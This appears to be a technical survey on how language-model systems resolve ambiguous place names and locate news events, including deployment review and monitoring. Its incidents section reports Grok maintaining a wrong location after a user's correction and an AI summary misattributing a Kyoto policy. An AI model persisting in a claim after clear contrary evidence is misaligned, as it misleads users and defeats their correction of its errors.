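Nobody appears to have published a clean test of retrieval for ambiguous place names with a 2026 frontier model. Such a test would need only a few extra runs on texts that people have already annotated. At its simplest, the model would write full references for the same marked names twice, once with a candidate list and once without. The same geocoder would look up both sets of answers, and the score would include every name, with blanks counted separately.

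Overall accuracy could hide new errors, so researchers should also count how many names the candidate list corrects and how many it makes wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 names, the list corrects 50 errors and causes 20 new ones. The net gain is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. A user might still want to know which 20 names became wrong, particularly if they were all villages.

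Three further runs would show why the list helped or failed:

- In one, the model writes its own list of candidates from memory before it answers. If this works as well as the GeoNames list, the benefit comes from considering alternatives, not from the gazetteer.
- In another, the program shuffles the candidates. If the answers change, the model is relying partly on their order, which normally reflects population.
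- In a third, an invented name replaces the ambiguous one in both the article and the list, like the "Kolombo" that Fernando and colleagues used in their New Zealand test. If a model chooses the lesser-known Paris more often once both cities are called Kolombo, its associations with the name were probably misleading it.

Another useful test would be to remove the right place from some of the lists. Hu and colleagues tell their model that the right place may be missing, but the model may not follow that instruction. If it usually picks one of the remaining candidates anyway, the list needs an explicit "none of these" option before anyone uses the system in regions that GeoNames covers badly.

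## Deciding which of the places mentioned is where the event happened

A system can resolve every name in an article correctly and still put the event in the wrong place. News reports often name the reporter's city, the capital where officials spoke and a victim's home town as well as the site, and the system has to choose the site. This invented report mentions all four:

> PITTSBURGH, May 4. Charleston has ordered an inquiry into a walker's death. A footbridge in Hurricane, which the county last inspected in 2019, collapsed as a man from Huntington crossed it. Engineers from Charleston will examine the wreckage.

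Suppose the system knows that Pittsburgh is in Pennsylvania and the other three places are in West Virginia. Three simple rules for locating the collapse each choose a different wrong place:

| Rule | Choice | Reason | Distance from Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place mentioned | Pittsburgh | the reporter's city opens the article | about 280 km |
| Most frequent place | Charleston | two mentions, against one for each of the others | about 35 km |
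| Place nearest to "collapsed" | Huntington | five words away, while Hurricane is eight | about 37 km |

Charleston and Huntington are both within 161 km of the footbridge, so the usual distance test would count either one as correct. To test this step properly, researchers have to check which name the system chose.

If the system ignored associative mentions, which only involve a place, just Pittsburgh and Hurricane would remain. But if the report added that the man died in a hospital in Huntington, the mention of Huntington would be literal, and the system would have to work out that the collapse and the death happened in different towns.

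### Events with one place, several or none

*Geolocating Political Events in Text* (Halterman, 2019) defines the task separately for each event in a sentence. In the paper's example, the Turkish army and its Syrian allies gain a foothold in Tadif and Al-Bab and then launch an offensive on Bza'a, according to a spokesperson for Ankara. The foothold has two locations, the offensive has one, and the spokesperson's statement has none. For each event, a word gets a 1 if it names where that event happened and a 0 if it doesn't, so "Bza'a" is 1 for the offensive and 0 for the foothold.

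Whether to give an event a location can depend on the purpose of the map. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) discusses a sentence in which President Obama, speaking from the Rose Garden, denounces Russian actions in Syria. The paper suggests recording the denunciation without a location. That makes sense for a map of conflict, but someone mapping presidential speeches would want the Rose Garden recorded as the location.

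In Halterman's collection of about 8,000 sentences, 49% of the verbs that annotators examined had one location, 47% had none and 3% had several. Many of the verbs were ordinary ones such as "said", so attacks and protests probably lack a location less often. The sentences had 3.6 verbs on average, so one sentence can report several events in different places.

Whole articles are harder still. *Lost in Space* (Lee, Liu and Ward, 2016) examined 250 articles each on protests in China, fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and fighting in Syria. Nine in ten articles named more than one place. The articles on China contained 614 place words, but only 314 named the place of an event. More than 30% of the articles on Syria had several correct places, so any rule that returns one place per article would miss some of those places.

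Large event datasets have used simple rules to choose among the places an article mentions. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) chose the place name nearest to the action verb. It recorded Beijing as the location of a strike by more than 7,000 workers at a factory in Guangdong, in the far south of China. The article began with "Beijing" because the news agency had filed it from there, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this was the place name closest to "strike". Another program, CLIFF, relied on how often and in what order an article mentioned each place.

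Errors like this could lead a researcher to conclude that Chinese protests are concentrated in the capital. The system linked "Beijing" to the correct city and was wrong only in placing the event there, so the cause is not prominence bias, although the result looks similar.

### What trained models added

Lee and colleagues trained programs to decide whether each place word named the site of an event, using the neighbouring words, the number of mentions and the rest of the sentence. In one set of Chinese training articles, "in" or "of" often came before the site of an event, while "to" and "from" often came before another place. A place name followed by a month was usually the reporter's location. These patterns would correctly sort most of the places in the footbridge report, which has "in Hurricane", "from Huntington" and "PITTSBURGH, May".

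The programs chose correctly close to 90% of the time when an article had one correct place. But Halterman points out that they could locate events only by province and recognised only the names on a list, so they would miss many rural places, which are often already underreported.

Halterman trained a neural network to take a sentence with one verb marked and pick out the places where the event described by that verb happened. Halterman counted an answer as correct only if the network labelled every word in the sentence correctly.

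| Method | Sentences completely right |
|---|---|
| Place nearest to the verb | 28% |
| Profile, which looks for one main place | 51% |
| Human research assistant | 73% |
| Halterman's network | 77% |

The nearest-place rule did even worse than it seems, because 47% of the verbs in the collection had no location. A program that never named a place would have been right for roughly 47% of sentences. Profile barely beats that figure, though it was designed for longer texts.

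Halterman concludes that the network performs as well as people. The evidence for this is weaker, because the human score comes from comparing one research assistant's answers with a set of Halterman's own labels. Halterman also made about half of the annotations in the collection, so the network may have learned Halterman's labeling habits better than the assistant did.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much depends on choosing the right place. Halterman used the network to locate Syrian military offensives in 15,000 news stories from 2016, and found that about 7% of civilian deaths occurred within one day and 1 km of an announced operation. With a 1 km limit, linking an offensive to a neighboring town would leave a nearby death unmatched. Linking it to the right town could also miss the death, because a gazetteer usually gives one point for the whole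 town and the death could be 2 km from that point, so the true share may well be higher.

### Asking a language model where the event happened

*Mordecai 3* (Halterman, 2023) uses a ready-made question-answering model to choose the event's location. The model takes a passage and a question, such as where the footbridge collapsed, and returns the words that answer it. It needs no new training examples for each type of event. The paper reports that Mordecai 3 found exactly the right entry for 82.8% of place names and the right country for 94.2%. It gives no score for linking events to places, so these figures don't show how often the system would choose Hurricane over Huntington.

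*Enhancing Event Candidate Acquisition for Event Linking* (2026) gives a language model the text with one event marked and asks for the places tied to that event. The model is instructed to avoid very broad places unless the text explicitly connects them to the event. It can return several places or an empty list, so it doesn't have to name a location for an event such as a spokesperson's statement.

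Two of the other instructions could cause errors. One is to give the character position of each name, which language models often get wrong. The other is to "prefer short, precise spans over long phrases", which works for "Hurricane" but could reduce "5 km south of Hurricane" to the name of the town.

The search agent that Cafferata and colleagues built for humanitarian reports adds a note on the context of each place, for example that an earthquake happened in Buenos Aires. A map-maker could use these notes to separate disaster sites from donor countries and hospitals. The researchers scored the agent's choice of gazetteer entries but not its notes, so the accuracy of the notes is unknown.

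Recent language models probably link events to places better than the 2019 network, partly because they can read a whole article at once. Halterman's annotated sentences are public, so researchers could test this directly. They should also ask a model about two events in the same text and check that its answer changes when the events happened in different places. Another of Halterman's networks often failed this check because its output hardly changed when a different verb was marked.

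### Central points that look like exact sites

When an article names only a country or state, or a town they can't find, many systems record the central point of the larger area. This does little harm if the point is labeled as standing for the whole area, but without that label it looks like an exact site.

In May 2014, a month after Boko Haram abducted more than 200 schoolgirls in Chibok, the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight published a map of kidnappings in Nigeria based on GDELT's data on events in the news. The map showed too many kidnappings at the centre of the country because GDELT placed a kidnapping there when a report gave no location for it. Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprints the site's explanation of the error.

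OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* traces an apparent hot spot in Kaduna state to this default. Kaduna is roughly 500 km west of Chibok. The hot spot was believable because the state did have some violence.

The map also counted news reports as separate kidnappings. GDELT had 151 kidnapping records for April 14, the day of the Chibok abduction. OpenNews attributes this number to repeated reports of that one event. The two errors can reinforce each other. If ten reports of one kidnapping all omitted the town, the map would show ten kidnappings at the centre of the country.

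A small share of events with unknown locations can create the largest peak on a map if the system places them all at one central point. Suppose 1,000 events are spread evenly over 100 towns, and the system finds the right town for 850 of them. Each town gets eight or nine events, while the central point gets 150.

The middle of a region can be a better guess than a poor search result. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* tested a system built on Mordecai 3 that looked for a place near the middle of the county and, if it found none, returned the middle of the county or state. Its average error was 94 km, worse than always returning the middle of the county.

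Coordinates don't show how exact a location is. ACLED, a database of political violence, gives latitudes to four decimal places, or about 11 m on the ground. Its records also have fields for the country and three levels of smaller units, and the lower two can be blank. A blank county field next to such precise coordinates may mean the location is approximate, but a separate field for precision is much safer. A map can then shade the whole state instead of showing a dot when only the state is known.

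Another option is to leave the location blank. Halterman argues that a wrong location is usually worse than a missing one, and designed Mordecai 3 so that it can reject all the candidates for a name. When the right gazetteer entry was missing, it rejected every candidate in 40% of cases on LGL, the collection of local news, and in 55% on GeoWebNews. In the remaining cases it chose a wrong place.

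### Sites described relative to a named place

Some reports describe the site by its direction or distance from a named place. For "eastern South Sudan", Cafferata and colleagues' agent chose the state of Eastern Equatoria, while the annotators recorded the whole country. The researchers think the word "eastern" led the model to look for a smaller unit.

Eastern Equatoria covers only part of eastern South Sudan, and the country's central point isn't in the east. No single gazetteer entry matches the area the phrase describes, so a rough outline of the eastern part of the country would be more useful than either answer.

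Central points also cause errors when a description includes a distance. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* quotes a New Zealand specimen label that gives a site as about 10 km north of Lake Wanaka, 1 km north of Makarora and near Pipson Creek. The lake is about 40 km long and runs roughly north to south. The label's writer must have measured from the northern end, but a program that measured 10 km from the lake's central point would put the site in or beside the lake.

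That paper fine-tuned a language model on such labels from several regions. On average, the model placed 65% of them within 10 km of the correct point. It did best in New York state, with 85% within 10 km and 67% within 1 km. Locating one description by hand can take 5 to 90 minutes, depending on the method, so even approximate answers could save a lot of work. News is likely to be harder because an article may describe several sites, while a specimen label describes only one.

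Masis and O'Connor used rectangles instead of points, which suits phrases such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". In their main design, a geocoder finds the places mentioned, and then the model draws the rectangle. They tested this design on 1,000 descriptions from Wikipedia.

They scored the rectangles in two ways. Area precision is the share of the predicted rectangle that lies inside the correct one, and area recall is the share of the correct rectangle that the prediction covers. The overlap score combines them:

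overlap score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct rectangle is 10 km by 10 km, a predicted rectangle of 20 km by 20 km that contains it has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an overlap score of 0.40. The best system in the paper, a fine-tuned Qwen model with Google's geocoder, scored only 0.27, so its rectangles were at best a rough guide to the area. An earlier system based on grammar rules had a similar score of 0.24, but it gave predictions for only 53% of the descriptions, compared with 91% for the Qwen system.

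Models drew larger rectangles when they had correct coordinates, and these rectangles covered more of the correct area. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, area recall rose from 0.17 to 0.43, while area precision fell only from 0.20 to 0.17. The larger rectangle would be more likely to contain the site a search party was looking for, but it would also include more irrelevant ground.

Models also left out minus signs, which can move a place to the other side of the world. If Houston's longitude loses its minus sign, the point lands in Tibet. A program can catch this easily by checking that the point is in the expected country.

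### Using photographs to settle the location

A photograph can connect a place name to an event more directly than text does. If a picture shows a restaurant sign above a flooded street, the flood is probably at that restaurant. But the sign may belong to a chain with dozens of branches, which is the problem *DisasterTD* tries to solve.

The researchers used 1,000 photographs that people had posted on Twitter during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The system locates each one in three steps:

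1. GPT-4o reads the street signs, shop names and other text in the photograph.
2. Google's map services return places that match. The system can limit this search to the disaster area.
3. An image model compares the photograph with aerial pictures of each candidate, using street-level pictures to help bridge the difference in viewpoint. The most similar candidate becomes the answer.

The table compares the full system with a version that stops after the map search.

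| Names in the photograph | Photographs | Within 1 km, names only | Within 1 km, names and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear name | 272 | 60% | 79% |
| One ambiguous name | 275 | 30% | 65% |
| Several clear names | 302 | 59% | 76% |
| Several ambiguous names | 151 | 32% | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 47% | 72% |

Images helped most where the names were ambiguous, as one would expect if they were used to tell apart branches of the same chain. The full system placed 71.6% of the photographs within 1 km, and 63.3% when it compared images without reading any names. The names helped much more with a weaker image model, Sample4Geo, which placed 34% within 1 km alone and 66% when it only had to choose among the candidates from the map search.

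The average error fell from 19.2 to 11.3 km. It remained high because a few photographs were still placed very far from the correct point, sometimes because the right place wasn't among the candidates.

The published accuracy may be too high for a system that gives only one answer. The paper reports that 52% of the photographs were located within 100 m, but that the median error was 0.68 km. If more than half the errors were under 100 m, the median would be too. The figures may differ because the paper's definition of accuracy allows an answer to come from several of the best matches, while its error figures use only the first. If so, a user who saw only the first match would get a location that was off by at least 0.68 km for half the photographs.

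All the photographs came from one hurricane, and the researchers selected ones with clear geographic clues. Aerial and street-level pictures may also be out of date or look very different from a flooded or badly damaged street. The researchers didn't measure how long the system takes, and comparing many candidates could take too long to produce a location in time for a rescue.

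## Running it in a live system: uncertainty, review and monitoring

A flood-warning service or a news map must handle every place name, including those it can't locate reliably. It can return a precise location or a larger area, ask the user, or send the case to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how far apart the likely candidates are and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When to answer less precisely, ask or call a reviewer

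Returning a larger area works well when the candidates are close together. If a report could mean either of two villages in one county, the system can return the county. Models also name countries more reliably than states or counties, so a coarser answer is more likely to be right. But a larger area is almost useless for "Hurricane", because the towns in Utah and West Virginia share only a country. The smallest unit that contains both Kansas Cities is also the United States, even though they are neighbours. A circle around the pair would be much more informative, so the system should measure the distance between candidates as well as compare their containing units.

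A chat assistant can simply ask whether the user means Hurricane in Utah or in West Virginia. It should accept "neither" as an answer, in case the right place isn't among the candidates. A program that processes yesterday's newspapers usually has nobody to ask, so it must publish its best answer, leave the location blank or call a reviewer. A review is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review

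If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check takes one minute, the check is worth doing when a wrong location would waste more than 20 minutes. That is nearly always true for a rescue request, but perhaps not for one dot on a national news map. This calculation depends on a realistic estimate of the chance of error, so operators should compare the system's confidence scores with its actual results before relying on the scores.

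The instructions also have to make clear that the model can leave a blank. Cafferata and colleagues built an agent for humanitarian reports whose instructions allow it to enter −1 for a place it doesn't find in GeoNames, but also require it to always give a valid GeoNames number and "get the closest one possible". A model that follows the second rule will return a wrong village where a blank would have been safer.

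### What to store with each answer

*Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models* (Ronco, Delforge and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for locating disasters in EM-DAT, a worldwide database that gives locations in free text. GPT-4o sorted each location description into provinces, counties and towns, and a program then searched for them in GADM, OpenStreetMap and Wikidata. The system located 14,215 disasters from 2000 to 2024, which is 92% of those with a description. It recorded 55% of locations at state or province level, 34% at county level and 11% at town level. Because the level is recorded, someone studying towns can leave out the coarser records.

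The prompt also shows why a database should keep the original wording. In its example, "Northern Nova Iguaçu" and "Nova Iguaçu" both become "Nova Iguaçu", which loses the direction. The model is also instructed to drop a state if the description also lists a place inside it, so a flood that affected a whole state and one named town would be recorded only under the town.

Each location has a reliability score from 0 to 4, based on whether the three sources have an entry and how well their areas agree. The score is useful for finding bad map data, but it can miss a wrong choice between places with the same name. All three searches start from GPT-4o's output, so if GPT-4o puts a town in the wrong province and that province has a town of the same name, the sources may all agree on the wrong town. Ronco and colleagues acknowledge that a village that appears in only one source gets a low score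 even when its location is correct.

For the report about the missing teenagers, a useful record would contain:

| What to store | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | the sentence, with "Hurricane" marked | finding shortened names and lost directions |
| Gazetteer identifier | the GeoNames number of the West Virginia town, and the date of the GeoNames copy | telling the town from the county |
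| Level of precision | town; the bridge's exact position is unknown | keeping the town's central point from looking like the site |
| Rejected candidates | Hurricane in Utah and in Kentucky | correcting a wrong choice quickly |
| Searches | the queries sent and the entries returned | checking that the look-up took place |

The last row matters because a model with a search tool may not use the tool. Columbia Journalism Review describes ChatGPT giving inconsistent answers to the same question about a US attack on Caracas, apparently because it searched the web one time but not another.

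Reusing stored answers can also cause errors. Ronco and colleagues save results so that the program doesn't have to search for a repeated location again. A news system should save results under the full reference, because saving them under the bare name would give every later "Hurricane" the location of the first one.

### Choosing which names to check

Suppose a system processes 10,000 names a day and gets 700 of them wrong. That 7% error rate is about that of the best fine-tuned system on the public collections. If staff can check 1,000 names and choose them at random, they will find about 70 errors and miss about 630.

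Reviewers could instead check the 1,000 names that the program flags as most ambiguous. The table shows results for different shares of all errors falling among those names, assuming that reviewers correct every error they see.

| Errors caught by the flag | Errors corrected | Errors left | Error rate after review | Checks per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as random) | 70 | 630 | 6.3% | 14.3 |
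| 30% | 210 | 490 | 4.9% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 350 | 350 | 3.5% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 490 | 210 | 2.1% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 630 | 70 | 0.7% | 1.6 |

Even a mediocre flag is three times as productive as a random sample. The GDELT Project says the number of places in a country that share a name is among the strongest influences on disambiguation. A flag could combine that number with how closely each candidate place fits the text. A flag based on the number alone could do worse than chance, because it would pick out London and Paris every time they appeared, although the famous city is usually the right answer.

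### How well disagreement predicts errors in UK local news

Bisiani et al. (2025) provide a measured example of such a flag. They annotated 182 local news articles from 142 British outlets, containing 1,313 mentions of places, including 512 of buildings, roads and other structures. For each name, two annotators chose the local authority district that contained the place, and they agreed 95% of the time.

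The researchers then gave the same task to four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The best-performing prompt contained the article, the name of the website that published it, the possible districts and a worked example. Mistral did poorly, so the researchers left it out and used the majority answer from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. If all three answers differed, the program picked one at random.

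| Names included | Share of names | Same answer as the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 87% |
| At least two models agree | 90% | 93% |
| All three agree | 68% | 97% |

Out of 100 names, the vote gets 13 wrong. About 6 of these errors are among the 90 names with a majority, so about 7 are among the 10 on which all three models disagree. A reviewer who checked only those 10 would see about half the errors. Flagging them works well partly because at most one of three different answers can be right, so a random pick among them will be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

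Checking every name on which the vote wasn't unanimous would catch about 84% of the errors, but reviewers would have to check 32% of the names. If the same shares held for the system with 10,000 names a day, they would check 3,200 names and find about 590 errors. The extra 2,200 checks would find about 240 of those, or one error for every nine checks. A more accurate system might well have a different pattern of disagreement, so operators need to measure the pattern on their own texts.

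Reviewers also make mistakes. The 95% agreement suggests that each annotator was wrong about 2.5% of the time, if they seldom made the same mistake. At that rate, reviewers checking 1,000 random names would correct 68 errors and introduce 23, a net gain of 45. If they checked 1,000 names selected by a flag that catches half the errors, they would correct 341 and introduce 16, a net gain of 325. Random checking is a poor way to correct a fairly accurate system, but it is still needed to measure the system's accuracy.

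### Small places and missing entries

The 87% in the table includes cases where the models correctly recognised that none of the listed districts was right. The method scored 78% as a complete system, which has to name the right district. The two gazetteers, from Ordnance Survey and OpenStreetMap, had no correct option for 149 names, about one in six of those the annotators reviewed. Buildings and roads were the most ambiguous, with 14.9 candidates on average, compared with 3.8 for towns and other administrative places.

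Bisiani et al. don't score small or colloquial places separately, so their study can't show how often a nickname or a minor road caused an error. A coarser answer can help when an entry is missing. In their study, using the middle of the chosen district for names without coordinates raised accuracy within 20 km from 70% to 76%.

Hu and colleagues ran their fine-tuned language model on the same names. It placed 99% of them within 161 km and 90% within 20 km, but only 80% in the right district. These results can't be compared fairly with the voting method's, because the two systems used different gazetteers.

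In the prompt experiments, telling the models which district a newspaper covers made their answers worse, although a newspaper's home area is normally a strong clue. The website's name may already have hinted at the area, and these small models may have relied too much on the district when an article mentioned places elsewhere. Operators should test such a clue before adding it to every request.

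### Why humanitarian reviewers accept more false alarms

Checking a system's answers doesn't help with places it never marked, so Cafferata and colleagues value recall over precision when experts will review the output.

Their results for GPT-4o show what that preference costs. The figures below are for every 100 real mentions and count partial matches as correct.

| Model and output | Real mentions found | Real mentions missed | False alarms |
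|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, list of names | 86 | 14 | about 10 |
| GPT-4o, marked copy of the text | 96 | 4 | about 32 |
| GPT-5, marked copy of the text | 99 | 1 | about 15 |

With GPT-4o, reviewers would have to dismiss about 22 more false alarms to gain 10 real mentions. That is worthwhile if one of the ten is a village that needs help, but not for a map that is published without review. GPT-5 found more places than either version of GPT-4o and caused far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o's marked copy, so a better model can make this choice much easier.

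Cafferata and colleagues also used their agent to flag mentions that might not be literal. It flagged 1,534, and two reviewers checked them and removed 205. That is more than seven checks per correction, so this flag was much less efficient than disagreement among the three models in the UK study. But the two flags are meant to catch different kinds of error, and the humanitarian annotations had already been through two rounds of correction.

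Reviewers' time is likely to matter more than computing time. At the speeds Hu and colleagues reported, their 2025 system would resolve 10,000 names in about 10 minutes, and the older version in about 80. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would need more than five hours on four graphics processors, not counting the geocoder searches. If a human check takes one minute, 1,000 checks take almost 17 hours. For a daily map, a slower model is probably worth using if it prevents even a modest number of errors.

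Urgent messages can't wait in a review queue for hours. A service can show their locations at once with a label such as "unchecked" and move them to the front of the queue. Skipping review altogether is riskier. 404 Media reports that the crime-alert app Citizen used AI to send out alerts that no person had reviewed, and that the errors included exposing people's names and license plates.

### What deployed services have measured

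Google has published one of the few accuracy figures for a system in regular use. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes a collection of 2.6 million flood records from news reports in more than 150 countries. A program translates articles from 80 languages into English, and Gemini checks whether each describes a real flood and extracts the flood's date and location. Google Maps then supplies the area's outline.

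In manual reviews, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time. The researchers judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example because they had the right administrative district or were within a day of the flood's peak. If the reviewed records were typical, about 470,000 of the 2.6 million records weren't accurate enough. The scores combine place and time, so they don't show how many floods were placed in the wrong town, or how many of those errors happened because two towns share a name.

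Google uses these records to train and test its public flood forecasts. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* reports that a manual audit of 100 alerts per continent found that some apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the records. If a record puts a flood in the wrong town, a correct forecast for the right town could also count as a false alarm, and the lack of a forecast for the wrong town could count as a miss.

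The GDELT Project was much less satisfied with the GPT-4-era models it tried, and found no model, prompt or workflow good enough for its worldwide event database. GPT-4 could miss more than half the places in a text, and its list of places changed between runs, sometimes omitting Moscow. GDELT preferred conventional geocoders and small models trained on geography, which were faster and cheaper. But it had built such systems itself, and language models have improved a lot since then, so its findings are more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing a system now.

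EM-DAT allows a before-and-after comparison of coverage. People had assigned administrative units to about 54% of the disasters with a location description, and the GPT-4o system located 92%. Part of the increase comes from including kinds of disaster that the manual work had left out. The higher share is useful, but it doesn't show that the locations are more accurate.

### Map tools for chat assistants

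Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that gives Gemini models access to data on more than 250 million places. The service returns the name, identifier and map link of each place used in an answer, and shows which part of the text each place supports. This makes answers easier to check, although Google's terms limit what developers may store.

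A developer can also send coordinates to tailor the results to an area. The user's position suits a question about nearby restaurants, but it could pull the answer towards the wrong place when the question is about a news report. If a reader in Utah asks about a newspaper report on the bridge in Hurricane, the coordinates of the newspaper's home town would be a better guide than the reader's.

Firebase's *Grounding with Google Maps*, from Google's platform for app developers, lists greater factual accuracy as a benefit of the tool. HERE Technologies' *Thanks to HERE Location Reasoning, your AI knows where it is* (2026) argues for the company's own map service and quotes its chief executive as having "hundreds of examples" of AI making errors with maps. Both claims are plausible, but neither gives an error rate. Calculating one from HERE's examples would require knowing how many questions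 the AI was asked.

No one seems to have published error rates for locating news events in the same live service before and after it added map grounding. Laboratory tests give some reason to expect an improvement. But Google's documentation mostly describes finding businesses and planning routes, where the user's question often makes the area clear. Success at those tasks would be weak evidence that a service can tell which place called Hurricane an article means.

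### Incidents involving wrong places

There also seems to be no verified public report of an assistant placing an event in the wrong one of two places with the same name. The documented incidents are of other kinds:

- According to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Kyoto City Spread on X* (2025), an AI news summary on X attributed a policy of Nagahama City to Kyoto City. X deleted the summary and apologised after Kyoto complained.
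- rdnewsnow reports that the chatbot Grok placed a video from the Russian city of Yaroslavl at a hospital in Toronto. When a user pointed out the Russian writing on the uniforms, Grok still answered that the event was Canadian.
- Pacifici (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, relays a Washington Post report about a US National Weather Service map with invented towns in Idaho. A local office had used AI to make the base map.

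A gazetteer look-up would probably have exposed the invented towns. It wouldn't have helped with Kyoto or Toronto, because both are real.

The lack of reported same-name incidents is weak evidence that they are rare. An invented town looks odd to anyone who knows the area, and Kyoto's officials had an obvious reason to complain. A report placed in the wrong town named Hurricane looks normal on a map, and the people who could spot the error may never see it. Operators are more likely to find such cases in their own records than in the news.

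### Monitoring after release

Reviewers who check only flagged names won't see the errors that the flag misses. In the UK study, 3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and models that share a prominence bias can easily agree on the same famous place. Reviewers should therefore use some of their daily checks for randomly chosen unflagged names.

In the earlier example, the staff could check 900 flagged names and 100 others. If the flag catches half of the 700 errors, 350 remain among the 9,000 unflagged names, a rate of 3.9%. The daily sample of 100 would contain about four errors. After 30 days, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the rate doubled, reviewers would notice within a week, because they would find about 55 errors instead of 27. The staff would make about 30 fewer corrections a day, but the loss would be smaller if the program dropped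 the least doubtful of the flagged names.

The sample should include enough names from each region, because an average can hide a fall in accuracy in one country. Operators should also watch for a sudden rise in blanks or for many events at one point. That point may be a default location, like the centre of Nigeria in the kidnapping data.

Changing the model, prompt, gazetteer or geocoder can alter the answers. Before making such a change, the operator can compare the old and new versions on the same recent texts. Running the old version twice would show how many answers change by chance, a problem GDELT had with GPT-4.

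Reviewers then need to check only the names on which the versions differ, because a shared answer is right or wrong for both. Suppose the versions differ on 300 of 5,000 names. If only the new version is right on 180 of these and only the old one on 80, the new version gets 100 more names right, a gain of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.6. Running the same test with map grounding switched on and off would supply the missing before-and-after figures with 300 checks.
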